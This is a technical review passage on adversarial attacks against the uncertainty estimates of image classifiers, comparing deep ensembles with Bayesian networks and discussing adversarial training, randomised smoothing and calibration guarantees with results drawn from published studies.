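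Fort and colleagues built their Gaussians from the last steps of ordinary training, so these Gaussians are only proxies for variational networks. The researchers also measured differences in predictions rather than in input gradients. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* gives the same explanation for why ensembles do better on unaltered data, and notes that the gains diminish beyond about five members. Applying this explanation to attacks goes beyond these findings.

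Members from one region should have similar gradients, so averaging them should offer little protection. Galil and El-Yaniv's dropout results are consistent with this. With 30 passes, the attack's increase in the area under the risk-coverage curve was only 12% to 14% smaller than for the same network without dropout. In the formula, that is a cosine of about 0.75, compared with 0.02 for their ensembles. But their dropout affected only the last few layers, so the passes would have been similar in any case.

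The HMC network in Feng and colleagues' study fits this explanation less well. It resisted attacks on uncertainty better than the variational networks, although it probably explored only one region of weight space too. HMC produces each draw by simulating a short movement through weight space, which in this network took 20 steps of size 0.001. With the usual settings, a weight moves by about 0.02 per draw, and by about 0.2 over 100 draws if successive movements are unrelated. If the network did stay in one region, something other than the number of regions would have to explain its better scores.

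The members of some ensembles may also stay in one region of weight space. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes an earlier finding that if a network is copied after some point early in training, and the copies continue training on the images in different orders, a straight line of low loss connects them. The *probly* ensemble for ImageNet starts from pretrained weights, so its members may be connected like this.

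The same finding suggests a controlled comparison between an ensemble of five networks trained from separate random starts and an ensemble of five copies that split from a single run after that early point. Both would use the same training method, and the experimenter could match their accuracy. If the number of regions matters, the split copies should be easier to attack, and averaging several variational networks trained from separate starts should make a variational model harder to attack.

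### Gradients that cancel in the average

The most far-reaching argument for Bayesian networks is that their members' gradients cancel completely. It starts from the data manifold, the set of realistic images, which occupies only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. If a network has zero loss everywhere on the manifold, its loss has no slope along the manifold, so any gradient an attacker finds must be at right angles to it.

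Carbone and colleagues proved that, for an infinitely wide network of this kind, another set of weights gives the same outputs on the manifold and the opposite gradient away from it. They conjectured that averaging over the posterior could cancel the two. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* proves this under the following conditions:

- The network is infinitely wide, and its weights have independent normal priors.
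- The average is over the exact posterior.
- The data manifold is a linear subspace, such as a line or a plane.
- The image under attack lies on that subspace.

The posterior average of the output's gradient then has no component perpendicular to the subspace. The gradient along the subspace is zero only if the loss there is also zero, which generally requires unlimited training data.

A pixel that is black in every training image shows how the cancellation works. The data contain no information about the first-layer weights attached to that pixel, so their posterior equals their prior, which makes positive and negative values equally likely. If an attacker brightens the pixel, each sampled network responds, but the responses cancel on average. In a deep ensemble, ordinary gradient descent never changes those weights, and their random starting values are also equally likely to be positive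 or negative. The responses therefore tend to cancel there too, but incompletely with only five members. The theorem thus describes an extreme case of the diversity argument, in which ρ is zero and the number of members is unlimited.

Real networks have finite width, and variational inference only approximates the posterior. Photographs do not lie on a flat subspace, although according to the paper that gives the proof, the gradients should still approximately cancel if the manifold is nearly flat around each image. An attack that begins with a random step leaves the manifold, where the average gradient need not be zero. Unfamiliar images usually lie off the manifold from the start, so the theorem does not cover attacks that lower the entropy of predictions on them.

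The theorem also allows the members to disagree, because the average gradient is zero but the variance of the gradient across members generally is not. A small movement away from the manifold therefore shifts the members' predictions in opposite directions. Suppose two members both give a class log-odds of 4, and moving the image by one unit in some direction changes these by +10 for one and −10 for the other. At the starting point, the average prediction has no slope in that direction. After a movement of 0.4, the log-odds are 8 and 0, the average probability has fallen from 0.98 to 0.75, and the predictive entropy has risen from 0.09 to 0.56 nats. A random first step is enough for the attacker to find a nonzero slope, so even perfect cancellation of the members' gradients would not stop an under-confidence attack.

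*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* also reports that averaged gradients became shorter as the number of posterior draws grew, and did so faster for HMC than for variational inference. This is weak evidence of cancellation, because averaging shortens gradients unless they all point in exactly the same direction. If the gradients cancelled completely, the length of their average would keep falling towards zero instead of levelling off. The paper acknowledges that an attack using only the gradient's sign still works when the gradient is very short. Even if cancellation occurs in finite networks, it did not protect Carbone and colleagues' networks once Feng and colleagues had corrected the attack.

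Synthetic data allow a direct test because the experimenter can choose the manifold. The paper's test used points on a line in a plane. The average gradient at right angles to the line shrank as networks became wider, both for HMC networks and for ordinary ones, but it stayed much larger for the ordinary ones. The next step would be to attack a classifier of this kind at several widths, with random starts. If cancellation matters, wider networks should be harder to trick into mislabelling an input, but their uncertainty should still rise when the input leaves the line.

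### Sampling noise in the attack

A variational network may also seem robust because the attacker estimates its gradient poorly. Under the same assumptions as before, an average over S draws has the following typical cosine with the exact average gradient:

√( Sρ / (1 + (S − 1)ρ) )

With ten draws, this is 0.95 for ρ = 0.5 and 0.73 for ρ = 0.1. With 100 draws, the value for ρ = 0.1 rises to 0.96. Diverse draws thus make the attack harder by shortening the average gradient and making it noisier. The attacker can remove the noise with more computation, but this does not lengthen the gradient.

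One published defence shows how large the effect of noise can be. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) attacked a classifier that adds random noise to several resized copies of an image and combines predictions from different layers. AutoAttack left it with 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A longer PGD attack lowered this to 54%, and replacing the rule for combining layers with a simple mean during the attack lowered it to 33%. Averaging gradients over several random passes lowered it to 28%, and using more steps, up to 100 passes per step, and a different loss lowered it to 11%. In a separate test, accuracy under attack no longer fell consistently beyond about 100 passes.

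An attack's success also depends on what the attacker averages. Tramèr and colleagues studied a defence that mixes each image with random others before classifying it. Its designers had attacked it by averaging several finished perturbations, which left about 57% accuracy. Averaging the gradients at every step lowered accuracy to 43.9%, close to the same network's 42.5% without the defence.

The CIFAR-10 comparison between ensembles and dropout fits this explanation, because Ledda and colleagues could compute the ensembles' gradients exactly but had to estimate dropout's from 30 passes. Noise may also have helped HMC in Feng and colleagues' tests, which used ten draws per step for every method. If HMC's draws varied more than those of the variational networks, ten draws would have given a less accurate attack direction. However, each attack took 40 steps with new draws, so the error could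 have largely averaged out. Ten draws were also enough for the label attack to cut HMC's accuracy on MNIST to 0.6%, about the same as for the other methods. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain all of HMC's advantage, though lowering entropy may need a more precise direction than changing a label.

Noise in the attack could explain HMC's apparent advantage over the variational networks, and this would be easy to check. Feng and colleagues kept 100 HMC draws, so an attacker could use all of them at every step and eliminate the noise. If HMC's scores then fell to those of the variational networks, the apparent advantage would have come from the attack.

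### Starting entropy and output scale

Two models can rank images the same way and still differ in how easily an attacker can push an image past a fixed confidence threshold. Suppose a two-class network gives its preferred class log-odds of 0.4, and moving the image by one unit changes them by at most 1. A probability of 0.9 requires log-odds of 2.20, so the image must move at least 1.80 units. If the network's scores were twice as large, the log-odds would start at 0.8 and change by up to 2 per unit, and the minimum would fall to 0.70 units. The minimum distance to an even split is 0.4 units in both cases, so larger scores make over-confidence easier to induce without bringing the decision boundary closer.

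HMC's output scale differed from that of the other three methods in Feng and colleagues' tests. On clean MNIST digits, its average negative log-likelihood was 0.20, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.82 for the true class, compared with 0.02 or less for the others. The inference method may have caused this difference, or the smaller training set that Feng and colleagues describe. The difference in scale could help explain why HMC's wrong answers under attack were less confident, but it does not readily explain why HMC also ranked images better. Doubling a two-class network's scores, for example, changes every image's entropy but not the order of the images.

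Ledda and colleagues' ensembles lost more variance than their networks trained with dropout. The two started with about the same uncertainty, so starting uncertainty does not explain the difference.

Very large scores can also make a network look more robust than it is, as they did in Carbone and colleagues' tests. Tramèr and colleagues examined a network whose highest score was near zero while the others were near −200. Standard attacks reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 24%, and dividing the scores by a constant lowered this only to 18%. An attack on the distances from which the network computed its scores reduced accuracy to below 0.5%.

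An experiment could separate scale from the other explanations by using temperature scaling to match the two families' average entropies on clean familiar images. If scale is responsible, the families should then accept similar numbers of attacked images at a fixed threshold. Any remaining difference in how they rank the images would need another explanation. A single temperature usually cannot match the families' average entropies on both familiar and unfamiliar images, so the experimenter should report the starting averages for both.

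### The geometry of raising and lowering entropy

An attacker who can change the predicted label can also raise predictive entropy. If the model prefers one class for the original image and another for the altered one, the preferred class must change somewhere on the straight line between the two images. At that point, two classes tie for the highest probability. Neither can exceed 0.5, so the entropy is at least ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Every point on the line lies within the same perturbation budget, so the attacker can use the image at the tie instead.

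Label attacks can show how vulnerable a model is to under-confidence attacks that nobody has run. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, Feng and colleagues reduced the accuracy of their dropout and variational networks from about 94% to 4% or 5%. An attack with the same budget could therefore raise the entropy of at least 88% of the test images to 0.693 nats or more. Kariyappa and Qureshi's transferred attack gives a similar figure for a deep ensemble. If that ensemble averages probabilities, an attacker without access to the weights could raise at least 80% of its test images to the same entropy at a budget of 0.03. Both families are vulnerable to under-confidence attacks at budgets this large, so any difference between them would have to appear at smaller ones.

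An attack that lowers the ensemble's entropy on an unfamiliar image must make the members confident in the same class. The members may initially predict different classes, so one perturbation has to move all of them. If it follows their average gradient, the diversity formula implies that each member's output moves 0.53 times as far as it would under an attack on that member alone. Attacking five members then requires about twice the perturbation budget of attacking one. This is an obstacle when the budget is small, but probably not when it is 8/255.

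An attacker can raise an ensemble's entropy without changing every member's prediction. If five members are certain of the same class and the attacker makes one of them certain of another, the average becomes (0.8, 0.2) and the entropy rises from zero to 0.50 nats. Switching a second member to that other class raises it to 0.67. Diversity should therefore make uncertainty harder to lower but offer less protection against raising it. An experimenter could test this by attacking the same moderately uncertain images with one, five and ten networks, and recording the smallest perturbation that lowers the entropy to 0.1 nats and the smallest that raises it to 0.69. As the number of networks grows, the perturbation needed to lower entropy should increase faster than the one needed to raise it.

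## Training and smoothing methods that limit the attack

A defender can train a network on attacked images so that its output changes less under attack, or average the output over random noise and prove a limit on how much any small change to the image can shift the average. The evidence for the training methods comes from failed attacks, so a stronger attack can overturn it. The smoothing guarantees hold against every attack up to a set size, but that size is small, and computing the guarantees takes many passes through the network for each image.

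### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training solves a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over θ: E[ max ℓ(θ, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

For each batch of training images, adversarial training searches for the perturbations that raise the classification loss most, usually with PGD, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Researchers developed the method to defend against attacks on predicted labels, but Ledda and colleagues argued in 2024 that it also narrows the uncertainty span.

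Their theory covers two classes and unlimited data. Let z be the true probability of class A for a given image. Ordinary training does best when the predicted probability p equals z. Now suppose an attacker can lower the predicted probability of either class by β. The expected loss becomes

−z ln(p − β) − (1 − z) ln(1 − p − β)

and its minimum is at

p = z − β(2z − 1)

which lies closer to an even split. With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the best prediction is 0.74 instead of 0.9, and its entropy is 0.573 nats instead of 0.325. An attacker who wants to bring the entropy down to some low value therefore has further to go.

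A higher starting entropy does not help against under-confidence attacks. If β stays at 0.2, the attacker can move the ordinary network's probability anywhere from 0.7 to 1, which gives entropies from 0 to 0.611 nats. For the adversarially trained network, the probability range is 0.54 to 0.94 and the entropy range is 0.227 to 0.690 nats, so both the lowest and highest reachable entropies are higher. To lower the highest one, training has to reduce β by making the output respond less to changes in the image. The derivation assumes a value for β and does not show how much training reduces it.

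For the upper end, Ledda and colleagues rely on the decision boundary, where a two-class network reaches its maximum entropy. If fewer label attacks succeed, fewer images can reach that boundary. The argument is weaker with ten classes, because entropy can approach its maximum without the label changing. For example, a network that gives the predicted class a probability of 0.2 and each of the others 0.089 has an entropy of 2.26 nats, close to the maximum of 2.30. Ledda and colleagues offer the theory as a guide, since real networks may not reach the equilibrium it assumes.

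### How much of the span remains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Ledda and colleagues then attacked 23 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist label attacks. They raised and lowered the entropy of 8,000 test images per dataset with 150 PGD steps, using a budget of 8/255 for the 15 CIFAR-10 networks and 4/255 for the eight ImageNet networks. These are some of the results:

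| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under label attack | Average span (nats) | Clean accuracy minus confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (2022) | 85.7% | 52.5% | 0.335 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 93.3% | 71.1% | 0.368 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 (2022) | 89.0% | 63.4% | 0.470 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 (2019) | 87.0% | 49.3% | 0.821 | 0.09 |
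| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 (2023) | 93.7% | 63.9% | 0.920 | 0.15 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L (2023) | 78.0% | 58.5% | 1.348 | 0.16 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 (2019) | 62.6% | 29.2% | 2.272 | 0.06 |

Without the network that has obscured gradients, the spans range from 15% to 40% of the maximum entropy on CIFAR-10 and from 20% to 33% on ImageNet. Among the other 14 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher accuracy under label attack tend to have narrower spans, but the rank correlation is only about 0.44. The two WideResNets in the table have almost the same accuracy under label attack, but one has a span twice as wide as the other's.

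The last column supports the prediction that adversarial training makes networks under-confident. The RaWideResNet was right 93% of the time, but its average confidence was about 66%. After the over-confidence attack, its confidence was still 19 points below its accuracy. Only five of the CIFAR-10 networks became over-confident on average under that attack, but four of the eight ImageNet networks did, one by 28 points.

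All 23 networks had adversarial training, so the results do not show how much it narrowed the span. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, 2024) included networks without adversarial training. They tried four attacks that raise or lower confidence without changing the predicted label, and measured expected calibration error with an equal number of images in each bin. The table gives the error in percent.

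| Images and budget | Training | No attack | Most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary | 3.1 | 18.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 20.7 | 25.6 |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | Ordinary | 3.7 | 47.2 |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | Adversarial | 9.0 | 13.5 |

Adversarial training clearly helped on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network had a larger calibration error without an attack than the ordinary network had under attack. But the attack on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network was probably far from the strongest possible. A budget of 8/255 is normally enough to change nearly every label an ordinary network predicts. An attacker who moved each image to just short of the decision boundary would lower the network's confidence to 0.5 or less. With 95% accuracy, the calibration error would then be at least 45%.

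### Whether a narrower span keeps the ranking

An operator can use temperature scaling to narrow the span of entropies an attacker can reach on any network. Suppose an attacker can move an image's log-odds between 0.5 and 4 in a two-class network. The entropy then ranges from 0.090 to 0.663 nats, a span of 0.573. Dividing the logits by four reduces the span to 0.109, but the attacker can still reverse the entropy order of the same pairs of images. The same effect could explain some of the narrow spans of under-confident networks.

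Ledda and colleagues measured the ranking directly with unfamiliar images. In one test they lowered the entropy of 800 images from CIFAR-100 classes that the networks had not learned, and in another they did the same to 800 MNIST digits. The AUROC values below show how well entropy separated each set from 8,000 unaltered CIFAR-10 images for six WideResNets, listed in order of span.

| Average span | CIFAR-100: clean | CIFAR-100: 8/255 | MNIST: clean | MNIST: 8/255 |
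|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.347 | 0.816 | 0.651 | 0.602 | 0.541 |
| 0.374 | 0.836 | 0.674 | 0.651 | 0.589 |
| 0.380 | 0.823 | 0.655 | 0.668 | 0.599 |
| 0.555 | 0.830 | 0.676 | 0.777 | 0.745 |
| 0.560 | 0.818 | 0.642 | 0.724 | 0.635 |
| 0.920 | 0.840 | 0.348 | 0.943 | 0.914 |

On the CIFAR-100 images, the network with the widest span fell below chance, while the others stayed above 0.64. On the digits, the same network was the best of the six before and after the attack. The network with the narrowest span barely separated digits from CIFAR-10 photographs even without an attack. A network's span on familiar images therefore did not predict how well it ranked unfamiliar ones.

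Five of the six networks still did better than chance on CIFAR-100 images at a budget of 8/255, an improvement on the ordinary ensembles in Ledda and colleagues' 2023 study, which rejected familiar images first at the same budget. But the results reported for the six networks do not include how well entropy separated right from wrong answers on CIFAR-10 itself, which matters most for selective prediction on familiar images.

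These were all single networks, each scored by the entropy of its one softmax output. They have no members whose disagreement could be measured, so the results cannot be used to rank deep ensembles against variational networks. Ledda and colleagues explain that adversarially trained Bayesian models are hard to find, and they leave model uncertainty to future work.

### Variational networks trained against an uncertain attacker

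Arce and colleagues trained variational networks of this kind in their 2025 framework paper. Ordinary adversarial training assumes that the attacker always finds the worst perturbation. They instead describe the attacker by a probability distribution p(x′ | x, θ) over the altered images x′ that a clean image x might become. Training then maximises

E_q[ Σᵢ E[ ln p(yᵢ | x′ᵢ, θ) ] ] − KL( q ‖ prior )

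where the inner average runs over the possible altered versions x′ᵢ of training image xᵢ. This is the usual variational objective with each clean image replaced by a random attacked one. If the attacker's distribution shrinks to the single worst image and q shrinks to a single set of weights, the method becomes ordinary adversarial training, apart from the prior.

The MNIST experiments used several attacker distributions. The mixed attacker adds plain Gaussian noise 40% of the time, and otherwise takes one gradient step on one of three losses, including an entropy loss, before adding noise. The learned attacker is a separate neural network trained alongside the classifier, and half of each batch stays clean.

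They also tested purification, which tries to undo the attack at test time without changing training. It averages the predictions for a sample of training images, weighting each by how likely the attacker would be to turn that image into the observed one. In the adaptive version below, the observed image also changes the weight of each posterior draw.

The table gives accuracy, with negative log-likelihood in brackets, at an L2 budget of 2. "Label, then entropy" is their version of PGD+.

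| Defence | No attack | Raise entropy | Label, then entropy | Label attack, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% (0.12) | 89% (0.41) | 53% (3.02) | 6% (16.33) |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 87% (2.82) | 79% (3.24) | 60% (5.54) | 14% (14.90) |
| Mixed attacker | 97% (0.22) | 94% (0.43) | 87% (0.91) | 70% (2.88) |
| Learned attacker | 96% (0.38) | 93% (0.81) | 83% (1.89) | 60% (4.64) |
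| Adaptive purification | 89% (3.46) | 88% (3.38) | 84% (3.68) | 81% (4.10) |

The 50-step label attack remains the most damaging. Training on the mixed attacker raises accuracy from 6% to 70%, but the negative log-likelihood is 2.88, still worse than the 2.30 from assigning equal probability to all ten digits, so the model must be very confident in its remaining errors. Purification keeps the highest accuracy under this attack, but its predicted probabilities are worse than equal probabilities even on clean images.

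Against the attack that only raises entropy, the mixed-attacker defence improved accuracy by five points but left the negative log-likelihood about the same as without a defence. Arce and colleagues do not report entropy for these tests. Unlike the original PGD+, none of the attacks in the table lowers the entropy of wrong predictions, so the table does not show how well the defence works against an attacker who wants errors to look certain.

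In their selective prediction test with clothing photographs, which included an attack that lowers entropy, both training defences outperformed purification at every attack strength. This is the more useful evidence for a system that rejects uncertain inputs, although the results appear only in a plot.

The ordinary adversarial training in this comparison used a single attack step per image, without noise. The standard method uses several steps, so the gap in the table may be partly due to a weak baseline. Adding only Gaussian noise to the one-step attack raised the result under the label attack from 14% to 67%.

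The defence also worked against the entropy attack on wine-quality predictions. With the learned attacker, the root mean square error rose from 0.79 to 0.89, while the undefended network's rose above 15. On California house prices, however, the network trained on the mixed attacker had a larger error under the entropy attack than the undefended one (0.52 compared with 0.45).

Training against the mixed attacker took about twice as long per batch on MNIST but did not slow down testing. Adaptive purification raised the time per image from 1.6 milliseconds to about 2.5 seconds, even with only five posterior draws and 100 training images.

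### Training on miscalibration and rescaling the confidence

Obadinma and colleagues designed two defences specifically for attacks that leave the predicted label unchanged. One of them, calibration attack adversarial training, replaces the usual training attacks, which aim to change the prediction, with PGD attacks that make the network over-confident or under-confident in the same prediction.

Compression scaling raises low confidence scores after prediction, without changing the network. It divides the confidence range into bins and maps each bin to a narrower, higher range by choosing a softmax temperature for each image. The reasoning is that an accurate classifier should usually be confident, so under-confidence attacks harm its calibration most.

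Scaling the confidences can greatly reduce the measured calibration error without repairing the ranking. Obadinma and colleagues prove that the maximum-miscalibration attack can raise the error to at most 1 − q/K, where q is the accuracy and K the number of classes. With 90% accuracy and ten classes, that is 0.91. If the scaling squeezes all confidences into the range from 0.8 to 1, the worst case falls to 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. But if the scaling also preserves their order, the attacked network still gives every wrong answer higher confidence than every right one. The scaling would also raise confidence on unfamiliar images.

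Obadinma and colleagues tested a wide range of defences and recalibration methods, including these two, and concluded from the calibration scores that significant limitations remain. In related work, Emde and colleagues trained on images chosen to worsen the Brier score or a bound on calibration error, and found that this can improve the calibration they could guarantee.

### Guarantees from random noise

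Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image and averages the network's outputs. If the average probability of a class is p, then after any change of L2 length up to ε it must lie between

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ ) and Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For p = 0.9 and ε = σ, the limits are 0.61 and 0.99. In practice the limits hold with high probability, because the system estimates p from a finite number of copies.

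The guarantee weakens quickly as the budget grows. The usual CIFAR-10 budget allows an L2 change of at most 1.74. At that size, even with heavy noise (σ = 0.5 for pixel values between 0 and 1), the lower limit for p = 0.9 falls to 0.014, which rules out almost nothing.

*Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) tightens the limits by using the distribution of outputs across the noisy copies as well as their average. If only the average is known, and it is 0.55, it is guaranteed to stay above one half only for perturbations up to 0.126σ. But if every noisy copy is known to give exactly 0.55, the average stays at 0.55 after any perturbation.

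A few extreme values can distort an average, so *Detection as Regression* (2020), a paper on detecting objects in images, smooths with the median instead. The same method can be applied to entropy, which is not a probability. After a change to the input of length σ, the standard deviation of the added noise, the median stays between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the original noisy outputs. If those percentiles of an image's entropy are 0.2 and 0.9 nats, no attack of that length can move the median entropy outside that range.

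Smoothing uses only the model's outputs, so an operator could apply it to either family, but the amount of computation differs. With 1,000 noisy copies of an input, computing predictive entropy for each copy takes 5,000 forward passes for a five-member ensemble and 100,000 for a variational network with 100 weight draws. If the system needs only the average class probabilities, it can use one random ensemble member or weight draw per copy, which takes 1,000 passes in either case.

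### Smoothing for Dirichlet-based models

Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, attacked and smoothed Dirichlet-based models. Such a model outputs a distribution over class probabilities in one pass, and the width of that distribution serves as the uncertainty estimate. Of the four models they tested, DDNet is the closest to a deep ensemble because it learns to reproduce an ensemble's predictions.

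Kopetzki and colleagues measured how well DDNet's uncertainty separated CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers, using the area under the precision-recall curve. Raising the uncertainty of the CIFAR-10 images with an attack radius of 0.5 reduced the area from 82.8% to 28.9%, and lowering the uncertainty of the house-number images reduced it to 20.8%.

They then set an uncertainty threshold for calling an image unfamiliar and used smoothing to certify that decision. The table shows the percentage of images that DDNet both identified correctly and certified.

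| Training | Familiar, σ = 0.2 | Unfamiliar, σ = 0.2 | Familiar, σ = 0.5 | Unfamiliar, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.7 | 8.7 | 53.0 | 77.6 |
| With noisy images | 58.0 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 45.1 |
| With label attacks | 33.8 | 61.6 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| With uncertainty attacks | 4.4 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

A score of 100% for unfamiliar images is worthless when the score for familiar ones is zero, because the model then labels every image unfamiliar. It is also certified to keep making this mistake under attack, and Kopetzki and colleagues consider such certified errors worse than adversarial examples. Training with noisy images gave a better balance, but no setting did equally well on both groups. The fixed threshold may be part of the problem, since added noise can push the uncertainty of both groups to the same side of it.

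In the 2021 version of their paper, Kopetzki and colleagues report that a method using median smoothing significantly increased robustness, while adversarial training had only a minor effect. RobustBench results are more favourable to adversarial training, but they came from ordinary softmax networks that were extensively trained this way.

The guarantee also depends on the uncertainty measure. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) compares entropy, confidence and the margin between the top two classes in smoothed classifiers with an uncertainty threshold. Under one of its guarantees, the margin gave the highest certified accuracy for every model. The margin reduced the share of images certified as both correct and certain for only two models.

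In 2020, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein trained a network to give low-confidence predictions throughout an L-infinity ball around each unfamiliar training image, and used interval arithmetic to compute an upper bound on its confidence there. The bound limits over-confidence attacks without requiring noisy copies of the input at test time. The method requires a special training procedure with examples of unfamiliar images, and it does not stop an attacker from raising the network's uncertainty on familiar ones.

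### Bounds on calibration

Emde and colleagues extended guarantees from single images to a whole test set. Smoothing certifies that, within the attack budget, each label cannot change and each confidence stays between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. The worst possible Brier score for the top class is then the average of (1 − l)² for correct predictions and u² for wrong ones. The formula is simple because the attacker's best choice for each image does not depend on the others.

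Expected calibration error is harder to bound, because a change in confidence can move a prediction into another bin, and errors within a bin can cancel. Emde and colleagues formulate the worst case as a mixed-integer program that optimizes each prediction's bin and confidence together. They solve it only approximately, so the true worst-case calibration error could be higher than their estimate.

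Neither quantity limits how much an attack can change the ranking of predictions by confidence. Suppose a test set has nine correct predictions with confidences certified to lie between 0.61 and 0.99, and one wrong prediction with confidence certified to lie between 0.3 and 0.7. The Brier score cannot exceed 0.19, but these limits still allow an attacker to make the wrong prediction more confident than all nine correct ones.
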